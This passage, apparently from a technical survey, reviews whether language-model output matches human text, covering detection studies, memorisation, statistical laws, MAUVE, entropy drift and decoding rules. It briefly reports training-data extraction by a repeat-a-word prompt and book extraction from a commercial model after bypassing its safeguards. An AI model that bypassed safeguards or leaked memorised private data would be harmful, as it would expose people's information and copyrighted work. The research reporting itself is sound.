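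Text from GPT-3, released in 2020 as a base model, was harder to spot. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which reviews earlier detection work, untrained readers could not distinguish it from human writing, and training the readers raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

Most recent studies test post-trained models, and the most careful of them found that some readers are very good at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro write a counterpart to each, with the same title and a similar length. Four annotators who rarely or never used language models for writing recognised 57% of the machine-written articles in the first batch, but they also flagged about half of the human ones. Five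 annotators who often used such models for writing recognised 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The majority vote of these five misclassified one of the 300 articles.

The five readers had no training or feedback. They identified generated articles by words the models often use, such as "crucial" and "testament", and by formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions. Their skill was uneven. One of them caught 87% of the articles by GPT-4o but only 17% of those by o1-pro, and none after the researchers instructed o1-pro to write more like a human.

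Some of the habits that helped readers recognize the generated articles may come from post-training, so these results do not show how well the same readers would recognize a base model's text. Russell and colleagues also set the temperature to zero for three of the five batches, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token, so those articles were not random samples from any model's distribution.

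Other recent results fit the idea that experience helps people detect machine-written text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy at this task over about 9,000 examples in several languages. In an experiment in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those told immediately whether each answer was right improved significantly. They had started with wrong ideas about machine-written text, for instance about how stiff its style would be. Subject expertise seems to help less. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly labelled 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

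*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes that people cannot tell machine-written text from human text, but it is poor evidence for that claim. Participants rated news fragments on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human, and their ratings of human text did not differ significantly from their ratings of the output of six models. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so only some 46 of the 2,318 judgements were of human text. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments would have made more than 5,000 judgements.

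In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a computer program at the same time, asking their own questions, and then decide which was the person. The judges chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) 56% of the time when both models were given the same prompt to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose GPT-4o, a baseline without the persona prompt, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. A model that can pass as human may therefore not do so by default.

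None of these experiments can establish that a model's distribution matches that of human text, because readers judge one text at a time. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) describes a study in which raters could not distinguish personal stories by two versions of ChatGPT from stories by people. The older version used a less varied vocabulary than the human writers, and the newer one used a more varied vocabulary. These differences appear in averages over many stories, which a reader judging a single story cannot see.

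### New text and copied text

A language model could also produce convincing text by repeating text it has memorised. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* They checked whether sequences of words in the output of GPT-2 and three smaller models also occurred in the training data. They ran the same check on human-written text that the models had not seen, because people reuse phrases too.

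The models' text was less novel than the human text at the scale of neighbouring words, but as novel or more so at the scale of whole sentences. GPT-2 mostly combined familiar short phrases in new ways, and it also coined new words, most of them correctly formed. McCoy and colleagues read the new text closely and found it usually grammatical but fairly often nonsensical, for example because it contradicted itself. Some of the text was copied, however, including passages of more than 1,000 words.

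Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) searched for such copies in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 200,000 samples from GPT-2 with each of three methods and ranked them by signs of memorisation, such as GPT-2 giving a sample a much higher probability than a smaller model did. Both models give common sentences a high probability, but a model should give a string of random characters a high probability only if it has memorised it. Of the 1,800 samples they checked, 604 were copies of training text, including news stories, software licences, web addresses and the contact details of real people. Some of the copied text appeared in only one training document.

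The researchers selected the candidates because they looked memorised, and did not check the rest of the 600,000 samples. The fact that a third of the candidates were copies therefore doesn't show what fraction of GPT-2's output is copied. The copies they found only give a minimum for how much copying the samples contain.

Correct imitation also requires some copying. Many web pages contain the same software licence word for word, so a model that matched the text distribution exactly would reproduce it too. But a model that regularly writes out an address that appeared once in 8 million documents gives that address far more probability than it has under p*.

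In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found that models reproduce more of their training data when the models are larger, when a passage occurs more often in the data, and when the prompt quotes more of the passage. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured memorisation of books directly from a model's probabilities. They gave the model a short excerpt from a book and used the chain rule to compute the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. For about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model gave the correct continuation a probability above one half.

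That requires an average probability of about 0.986 per token. Zhong and colleagues measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token on Reddit stories with a Llama model of the same size. At that loss, the probability of 50 particular tokens would be about 1 in 4 × 10⁵⁵. The novel is an extreme case, since many copies and quotations of it circulate online. Cooper and colleagues found that most models had not memorised most of the books they tested.

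Post-training hides memorised text without necessarily removing it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted thousands of training passages from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word forever, which sometimes led it to produce unrelated text instead. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only about 4% of it from GPT-4.1. These attacks show what a model can reproduce when someone tries to extract it, but they provide little evidence about how original its ordinary output is, which McCoy and colleagues studied.

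### Word frequencies, vocabulary and distant words

To compare large bodies of text, researchers first turned to regularities that linguists had found in human writing. Zipf's law concerns how often words occur. If the words of a text are ranked from most to least frequent, the frequency of the word at rank r is roughly

F(r) ∝ r⁻ˢ,

with s close to 1. If the most frequent word occurs 60,000 times, the tenth occurs about 6,000 times and the thousandth about 60 times. Heaps' law describes how the vocabulary grows. The number of different words in a text of n words is roughly

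V(n) ∝ nᵝ,

with β below 1, because a longer text repeats more words. At β = 0.77, a text ten times as long has about six times as many different words. Researchers widely regard Heaps' law as a consequence of Zipf's, as *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) explains, although the derivation has complications.

Both laws concern counts, and Zipf's would survive if someone shuffled all the words. Long-range correlation depends on their order. Rare words tend to come in clusters: a chapter about a shipwreck uses many sailing terms, and then they disappear for a hundred pages. One way to measure this is to take the rarest sixteenth of the words in a text and list the intervals between them, r₁ to r_N. If the intervals have mean μ and standard deviation σ, their correlation at distance d is

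C(d) = 1 / ((N − d) σ²) · Σ (rᵢ − μ)(rᵢ₊d − μ).

C(d) is close to zero when the intervals at one place carry no information about those d places later. The text has long-range correlation if C(d) stays positive and falls only as a power of d.

Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017), in *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*, applied all three tests before transformers were common. They trained a recurrent network on about 4 million characters of Shakespeare and used it to generate 2 million more. The frequencies of words and word pairs were almost identical to Shakespeare's. Vocabulary also grew as a power of text length, but slightly faster than Shakespeare's, because the network worked letter by letter and kept producing new words. The network failed the long-range test. Shakespeare's correlations declined slowly up to a distance of about 1,000, while the network's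 were around zero at every distance. The results for the Wall Street Journal were similar, though the human correlations extended only to a distance of about 100.

Zipf's law is an easy test to pass. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii's network roughly followed the law before any training, when its output was random characters. In random text, each extra letter in a word multiplies the number of possible words and divides the probability of each one, which together produce a power law. Training smoothed the rank-frequency curve and slowed the growth of the vocabulary.

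In *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, Meister and Cotterell (2021) found that the generated text that followed Zipf's law most closely was also the worst to read. It came from a simple model that looked at only the two preceding words, combined with a decoding rule called beam sampling. The human text itself did not fit the law well. They therefore compared generated text directly with human text, training several types of network on English Wikipedia and comparing a million samples from each with a million held-out texts.

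Their main measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of real documents and 43% of generated ones have at most 20 words, for example, the distance for length is at least 0.03. With ancestral sampling, two of the networks had these scores, where lower is better:

| | Transformer | Recurrent network (LSTM) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on real text | 23.5 | 49.3 |
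| Distance for word frequency by rank | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Distance for document length | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Distance for share of very common function words | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| Distance for share of numbers and punctuation | 0.081 | 0.037 |

The recurrent network was much worse at predicting real text, yet it matched three of the four properties better. A model can therefore get better at prediction without its output matching human text more closely on every statistic. The hardest property to match was the number of different words in a document of a given length. Most models missed the human trend, and the gap grew with document length for all of them. The transformers used too few different words in long documents, which Meister and Cotterell link to such models' tendency to repeat themselves.

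All of these differences were statistically significant, but that means little at this sample size. With a million documents on each side, a distance of only about 0.003 between the distributions of document length would be significant at the 0.1% level. Meister and Cotterell point out that samples this large make nearly any difference significant, even a trivial one. The size of a difference, or a comparison between two models on the same measure, is more informative than whether generated text differs significantly from human text.

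Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii thought their network might have failed the long-range test because it saw only the last 128 characters. Current base models have contexts hundreds of times as long, and Lufkin and colleagues found that predictions kept improving over tens of thousands of tokens of context. But people wrote those contexts, and a model can use a well-organised text to improve its predictions without being able to write one.

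*Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2025) repeated the word-count tests on newer models. The laws held only in a narrow range of temperature, the setting that controls how random sampling is. For most of the base models, the best temperature was close to 1, the value used in ancestral sampling, and it did not depend on the model's size.

Base models also match human style well. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares human and generated texts on several dimensions of style. A base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall, ahead of the post-trained models. An older base model from OpenAI also did well, possibly because its training data contained no text written by earlier models.

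Models match human text less closely in conversation. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) reports that models' replies repeated more words from the utterance that prompted them, and stayed closer to its meaning, than people's replies did. In base Llama models, this excess similarity was almost the same at 70 billion parameters as at 1 billion (0.061 and 0.060 for words, 0.029 and 0.027 for meaning). Post-training increased the excess similarity in meaning at both sizes.

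### Comparing whole distributions with MAUVE

With a list of separate statistics, it is unclear how to combine them and which ones are missing. MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces the comparison to one number between 0 and 1, where 1 means no measured difference.

1. Collect several thousand human texts and as many generated ones. The original experiments used 5,000 of each.
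2. Run each text through a language model, such as GPT-2, and keep the vector at its last position. Texts with similar content and style tend to get similar vectors.
3. Sort all the vectors, human and generated together, into a few hundred clusters of near neighbours.
4. Compute the share of human texts in each cluster, which gives a histogram h, and the share of generated texts, which gives a histogram m.
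5. Mix the two histograms in every proportion, r = λh + (1 − λ)m with λ between 0 and 1, and compute KL(m ‖ r) and KL(h ‖ r) for each mixture.
6. Plot the points with coordinates exp(−c KL(m ‖ r)) and exp(−c KL(h ‖ r)), where c is a constant, usually 5. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

Because the mixture r contains some of both histograms, both divergences stay finite for every λ strictly between 0 and 1, even when one histogram has an empty cluster. A plain KL divergence would be infinite in that case. A high KL(m ‖ r) means that the model writes kinds of text that people do not, while a high KL(h ‖ r) means that it leaves out kinds that people do write.

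Suppose human text and the output of the two invented models from the discussion of cross-entropy fall into three clusters, for news, forum posts and nonsense. The human shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Model A writes only news, so its shares are 1, 0 and 0. Model B writes 10% nonsense, and its shares are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. With equal mixing and c = 5, model A's point is (0.24, 0.49) and model B's is (0.90, 0.77). The areas under the full curves are about 0.28 for A and 0.91 for B, so MAUVE also ranks B above A. Unlike KL divergence in either direction, it gives both models a finite penalty.

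Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE scores agreed closely with people's preferences between versions of GPT-2, and that larger versions scored higher. They attributed the agreement to the way the score balances the two kinds of error. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell disputed this explanation in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022). MAUVE in theory compares two distributions over texts, but in practice it compares two histograms over clusters, which they showed is not a close approximation. Two models that never produce the same text can have identical histograms and so get a perfect score.

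They also replaced MAUVE's divergence with older ones, including ordinary KL divergence, while keeping the clusters. The resulting scores agreed with human judgements at least as well as MAUVE's, so MAUVE's agreement with those judgements comes mostly from the clusters. Further tests suggested that the clusters are useful because the vectors reflect grammar and coherence but largely ignore surface features, and readers probably judge text in much the same way.

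This makes MAUVE reasonable for ranking models by how their output reads, but poor for deciding whether a model has learned p*. A wrong frequency of function words, a copied passage or a missing subtopic affects the score only if it changes which clusters the texts belong to. In the example, model B would have scored 1 if the nonsense had been split equally between the news and forum-post clusters.

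### Rare sequences

Most distinct sentences are rare, but together these rare sentences make up a large share of all text. Researchers cannot directly check whether a model gives a rare sentence the right probability, because its probability under p* is unknown. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) used an artificial language in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* to avoid this problem. They trained one model on natural text and treated its distribution as the true one. They then trained a second model on text sampled from the first and compared the probabilities the two models gave to the same sequences.

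The second models, both recurrent networks and transformers, gave sequences from the artificial language too little probability. They were bound to do so on average, because the KL divergence is never negative. But LeBrun and colleagues also found that the models underestimated less probable sequences more severely, which the mathematics does not require.

Since probabilities add up to one, the models had to assign the missing probability to other sequences. The researchers altered sequences from the artificial language to make them ill-formed, and found that the models tended to give these too much probability. One would expect this error from a loss that barely penalises putting a little probability on nonsense. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

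The artificial language is defined by a model's distribution and may lack some of the variety of human writing, so the size of the errors does not apply to real text. Models trained on human writing probably err in the same direction, because it should be no easier to learn. Samples from a model with these errors would contain fewer unusual but sensible sentences than human text, and more broken ones.

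### Entropy that rises during generation

An error on a rare token matters more in generation than in prediction, because the model has to continue from that token. One consequence can be measured without knowing p*. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities measures its uncertainty at each step. If p equalled p*, the average entropy on text the model generates would equal its average loss on human text.

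In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that text generated by language models has much higher entropy than human text. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text, but the entropy of its own long generations corresponded to a perplexity of 61.2, or about 0.95 nats more per token. The entropy started close to the value for real text and rose as the generated text got longer. It also rose in the other models they tested, which included both recurrent networks and transformers.

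A low loss does not prevent this. If a model has a divergence of ε nats per token, Braverman and colleagues show that over T tokens its entropy per token can differ from its loss by roughly

√(2εT) · ln M,

where M is the size of the vocabulary. No distribution over M tokens has an entropy above ln M, so the formula stops ruling anything out once ε reaches about 1/(2T). For a text of 1,000 tokens, that is only 0.0005 nats per token. The formula describes the worst case, and GPT-2's drift was much milder than the worst case.

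Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on base models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story from Reddit or a solution to a programming problem, had it continue, and compared 5,000 continuations of up to 1,024 tokens with the human originals. As the text went on, the models' entropy on their own output kept rising, while their loss on the human text stayed level or fell slightly.

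Increasing model size narrowed the gap between entropy and loss much more on code than on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted this gap to a power of the number of parameters. For the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, the exponent was about 0 on prose, which means no improvement, and −0.2 on code. For the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, it was about −0.13 on prose and −0.35 on code. At the newer families' rates, multiplying the number of parameters by a hundred would reduce the gap to about 55% of its original size on prose and 20% on code.

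They explain the difference with a simplified model that goes back to Zipf's law. Suppose a generator remembers every token in its training data and goes off course whenever it produces one that it saw only once, because it has not learned what should follow. If word frequencies fall as r⁻ˢ with s above 1, the probability of producing such a token after training on m tokens is proportional to

m^(1/s − 1).

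For code, where s was about 1.5, a thousand times more data makes derailment a tenth as likely. For the Reddit stories, where s was 1.11, the same increase only halves the probability, because the additional data keep bringing in new words that occur once. The same reasoning should apply to rare ideas and situations. The predicted exponents were close to the measured ones, but Cao and colleagues had only three collections and call for tests on more. They suspect the newer model families did better because developers finished pretraining them on cleaner, less varied text, but they could not verify this for models whose training data are not public.

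Braverman and colleagues prove that raising the probability of every whole text to a suitable power, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one, removes the mismatch without increasing the model's loss. But the rescaling requires summing over all possible texts, which no computer can do. Cao and colleagues describe an approximation that makes a token less likely if its continuations would have high entropy. It would need a separate predictor for every token at every position, so they offer it as proof that a solution is possible, not as a usable method.

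Developers and users accept a worse fit to human text in return for stable output. They alter the sampling probabilities or use post-trained models, and Cao and colleagues found that both methods lower entropy and raise the loss on human text. After instruction tuning, the largest models had too little entropy instead of too much. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports a related change in creative writing, where instruction tuning widened the gap in predictability between human text and the models' own text in at least 18 of 22 comparisons.

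## How the decoding rule changes what is sampled

Few people read plain ancestral samples, because most programs that run a language model apply a decoding rule that favours probable tokens or excludes improbable ones. Many of these programs let the user adjust the rule by changing a number. Depending on the rule, the same model can produce readable prose, endless repetition or gibberish.

### Temperature, truncation and search

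Temperature is a number T by which the program divides every score before it applies softmax:

p_T(v | prefix) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T).

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. Below 1, the most likely tokens gain probability and the others lose it. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Above 1, the distribution becomes flatter.

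Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, then rescales.

Suppose a model with a five-word vocabulary has to continue "She put the pan on the". The rules change its probabilities as follows.

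| Next word | Model | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| table | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| counter | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| floor | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.11 |
| moon | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The nucleus includes "floor" because the probabilities of the three most likely words add up to only 0.85. A temperature of 0.7 raises the odds of "stove" over "moon" from 10 to 1 to about 27 to 1, but "moon" can still be sampled. Top-k and nucleus sampling both remove "moon" and leave the odds between the remaining words unchanged.

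Top-k and nucleus sampling behave differently when the shape of the distribution changes between steps. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a single token might have a probability of 0.95. Top-k with k = 3 would keep two other tokens and make them slightly more likely, while a nucleus with a threshold of 0.9 would contain only the first. After "She was thinking about", hundreds of words are reasonable, and k = 3 would exclude nearly all of them. Holtzman and colleagues report that the nucleus usually contains between one and a thousand tokens.

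Beam search deterministically searches for a text that is highly probable as a whole. It keeps a fixed number b of partial texts, called the beam. At each step, it extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary, computes the probability of every extended text, and keeps the b most probable. When the texts are finished, it returns the most probable one. With b = 1, this is greedy decoding.

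A wider beam can find a more probable text. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. One of ten equally likely tokens follows A, but only one token can follow B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Beam search with b = 2 keeps both A and B after the first step, so it finds the text that starts with B, which has probability 0.4. A real model has too many possible texts to check them all, so beam search only approximates the search for the most probable one.

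### The most probable text is not a typical one

A good model's most probable text may not be its best, because the most probable sequence can be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely result of 100 flips is 100 heads, since heads is the better guess at every flip. Its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of 13%. About 94% of all runs contain between five and fifteen tails.

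In information theory, the usual runs are called the typical set. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) defines this set as the sequences whose average negative log probability per symbol is close to the entropy. The coin has an entropy of 0.325 nats per flip. A run with exactly ten tails averages 0.325 nats, so it is typical, but a run of only heads averages 0.105, so it is not. As sequences get longer, nearly all the probability falls on the typical set if the process generating them is regular enough. Ancestral sampling therefore almost always produces a typical text, while a perfect search for the most probable text would usually produce an atypical one.

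The most probable text can even be empty, because every further token multiplies the probability by a number below one. If a model gave each of 200 tokens a probability of two thirds, which is far more than it gives to human writing, the whole passage would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. Stopping immediately would be much more probable, even if its chance were only one in a million. Meister and colleagues cite a 2019 study of machine translation in which Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was usually the empty string. When Holtzman and colleagues used the two largest versions of GPT-2 to continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns, both models also stopped immediately with a beam of 64 or more.

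### Loops and nonsense from GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues measured how each decoding rule affects GPT-2's text. They prompted the 774-million-parameter version with openings of at most 40 tokens from web pages in the held-out part of its training collection, and generated up to 200 more tokens. They collected 5,000 continuations for each rule and computed their perplexity under GPT-2. They counted a text as looping if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

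They also computed a score called HUSE. For each rule, 20 people rated each of 200 texts for how typical it seemed. They then tested how well a classifier could separate generated from human text using only these ratings and the model's own probabilities. A score of 1 means the classifier did no better than chance.

| Decoding rule | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | |
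| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | |
| Beam search, b = 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | |
| Ancestral sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

GPT-2 assigned an average probability of about two thirds per token to the text it produced with greedy decoding and beam search, compared with 8% for human text. Much of the generated text repeated one sentence or phrase over and over. Text from wider beams looped less often, mainly because it was shorter. Holtzman and colleagues also found that loops reinforce themselves, because GPT-2 assigned a phrase a higher probability each time it was repeated. This held for most phrases they tried, even ones chosen at random.

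They suspect that human text is improbable by nature, because people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models trained in the same way would therefore not solve the problem. The coin example shows that part of the result can be explained without this assumption. Any sufficiently varied source produces sequences that are much less probable than its most likely one, and the coin's most likely run is itself a loop. But because the coin's flips are independent, the example doesn't explain why the model gives a phrase a higher probability as it is repeated.

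Text from ancestral sampling rarely looped, but it had nearly twice the perplexity of human text, in line with the rise in entropy that Braverman and colleagues measured. Readers would notice this as incoherence. For example, one sample about stranded whales mentions the migration of the "umidauda", apparently an invented bird. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the problem to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together receive too much probability. Training only weakly reduces this excess, and even a small amount at every step makes a bad token likely somewhere in a long text.

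Truncation helps because it removes the tail of low-probability tokens. If a model never gave an impossible token a probability above 0.001, any token above that threshold would have to be possible. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding all tokens below some threshold can guarantee that every token sampled has a nonzero true probability.

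A threshold also discards good tokens that are rare. If 2% of the tokens in human text fall outside the nucleus, nucleus sampling could never produce about 98% of human passages of 200 tokens. The truncated distribution gives those passages zero probability, so its loss on human text, by the measure used in training, is infinite. For the same reason, both truncation rules initially scored close to zero on HUSE, even though people favoured their output. For the published scores, Holtzman and colleagues mixed 10% of the original distribution back in, so the score of 0.97 is for a slightly looser rule than nucleus sampling itself.

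"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" concludes that nucleus sampling is the best decoding rule it tested. But its lead over top-k sampling with k = 640 is small, and k = 640 did as well or better at avoiding loops. The gap between k = 640 and k = 40 is much larger, so choosing k badly did more harm than choosing top-k over nucleus sampling.

### Typical sampling and later comparisons

Meister and colleagues proposed locally typical sampling, a rule that can exclude tokens for being too probable. Research on language processing suggests that speakers avoid words that carry very much or very little information, measured as the word's negative log probability. Meister and colleagues used trained models to measure this in human text, and found that the information in each word was usually close to the entropy at that step, which is the average information over the model's predicted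 distribution. Their rule therefore ranks tokens by how close their information is to the entropy, and keeps tokens from the top of the ranking until their total probability reaches a threshold.

In the pan example, the entropy is 1.33 nats. "Table" carries 1.61 nats of information, "counter" 1.90 and "stove" 0.69, so "table" is closest to the entropy, followed by "counter" and then "stove". With a threshold of 0.3, the rule keeps only "table" and "counter" and discards "stove", the most probable word. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps the same four words as nucleus sampling.

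To test typical sampling, Meister and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on stories from Reddit and had five people rate each of 200 stories per decoding rule for fluency, coherence and interest. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages for all the rules fell between 4.09 and 4.15, with a standard error of 0.02, and the human stories averaged 4.12. Typical sampling with a threshold of 0.2 had the highest rating but also the lowest MAUVE score, 0.78 against 0.95 for ancestral sampling. The ratings are a poor basis for ranking decoding rules because they do not separate GPT-2's stories from human ones. The raters were also paid online workers, and such workers did no better than chance in the detection experiment by Ippolito and colleagues. The clearer advantage of typical sampling was that changing its threshold had little effect on how repetitive the stories were, while top-k and nucleus sampling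 produced repetitive stories at many settings.

For summaries of news articles, beam search was rated highest, at 4.35 compared with 4.31 for the human summaries, though this difference is also too small to mean much. A summary has to follow its source, which leaves less room for generic or repetitive text. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) similarly argues that searching for the most probable text suits translation and question answering, where the input largely determines the output, while random sampling suits tasks that need variety.

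In more recent comparisons, the choice of rule also matters little at moderate settings. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT-5 compared stories and summaries from several rules with those from min-p, a newer rule that keeps every token with at least a certain fraction of the top token's probability. The test set that fraction to a fifth and used min-p with a temperature of 1.5. On stories, top-k won 54% of its comparisons with min-p, nucleus sampling 51% and typical sampling 43%. On summaries, all three won between 49% and 52%. Sampling at a temperature of 1.5 without truncation won none of the story comparisons and 2% of the summary comparisons. The judge was a language model, so small differences may reflect its biases.

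*Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports a small test in which 14 doctoral students rated stories by a post-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scoring creativity and coherence on a ten-point scale. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1, nucleus sampling, min-p and a new rule called top-H scored within 0.7 points of each other on both measures. At a temperature of 2, nucleus sampling scored almost three points below top-H on the measure labelled creativity. The published table also shows coherence rising with temperature, which is so implausible that the two labels may have been swapped. Whichever label is correct, the truncation rule made the most difference when the temperature had moved a lot of probability into the tail.

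### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

A low temperature makes likely tokens likelier at each step. One might expect it to make likely texts likelier in the same way, but that is a different operation. Sharpening whole texts means raising the probability of each complete text to a power α above 1 and rescaling:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α,

where the sum runs over all texts y. Braverman and colleagues correct the rise in entropy with a distribution of this form. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) prove that sampling tokens at temperature 1/α does not produce it.

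In the example of A and B, where the model gives A a probability of 60%, token-level sampling at a low temperature raises that probability, while sharpening the distribution over whole texts lowers it. At a temperature of 0.5, token-level sampling squares the probabilities of the first tokens, 0.6 and 0.4, to get 0.36 and 0.16, so it picks A with probability 0.36 / 0.52, or 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives each of the ten texts that start with A a weight of 0.06² = 0.0036, or 0.036 in total, and the one text that starts with B a weight of 0.16. The probability of A is then 0.036 / 0.196, or 18%. With a power of 4, which Karan and Du use, the probability of A is 84% with token-level sampling and 0.5% with whole texts.

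In general, sampling from p_α gives each possible next token v the weight

p(v | prefix)^α · Σ p(rest | prefix, v)^α,

where the sum runs over all ways to finish the text. The left factor is what token-level temperature uses. The sum measures how concentrated the continuations are. It equals 1 if only one continuation is possible and 1/n^(α−1) if there are n equally likely ones, so it is 0.1 for A and 1 for B when α is 2. Whole-text sharpening thus favours tokens that lead to a few highly probable texts over tokens that lead to many less probable ones.

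Karan and Du argue that this is useful in reasoning, where a token can look attractive and then lead to a series of uncertain guesses. The sum over all endings is impossible to compute, so they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling when one can only compute ratios of probabilities. The program writes a draft, picks a random position in it, and rewrites everything from there on. It then accepts the new version with probability

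min{1, [p(new)^α · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new | old)]},

where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version from the old one. The unknown sum appears in both p_α(new) and p_α(old), so it cancels. If the program repeated this indefinitely, its drafts would follow p_α exactly. In practice, Karan and Du build the text in blocks of 192 tokens and make ten attempts at rewriting after each block. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

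They compared the method with reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Whole-text sharpening | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

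The sampler came close to reinforcement learning on the two Qwen models and beat it on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, without needing training or a way to check the answers. On a set of programming problems, it beat reinforcement learning for all three models. But in each row of the table, low temperature alone accounts for more than 60% of the gain over ordinary sampling. Phi is already post-trained, so its results do not show what a base model can do.

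### Replies to the sharpening results

Two papers from early 2026 describe faster methods. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes one that takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as standard decoding but is up to ten times as fast as the original sampler. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy to the original at 7 to 40 times the speed. Its method extends many partial texts in parallel and occasionally replaces those that have become improbable with copies of more probable ones.

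Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) dispute that any of these programs samples from the sharpened distribution. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, they show that at α = 4 the rewriting sampler accepts a new draft almost only when it is more probable than the old one, and soon gets stuck. In one run of Power-SMC with 64 texts, the final texts descended from only six beginnings. A much simpler method recovered most of the gain. It wrote 16 texts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, replaced the rest with copies of the four most probable. On MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it answered 70.0% of problems correctly, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

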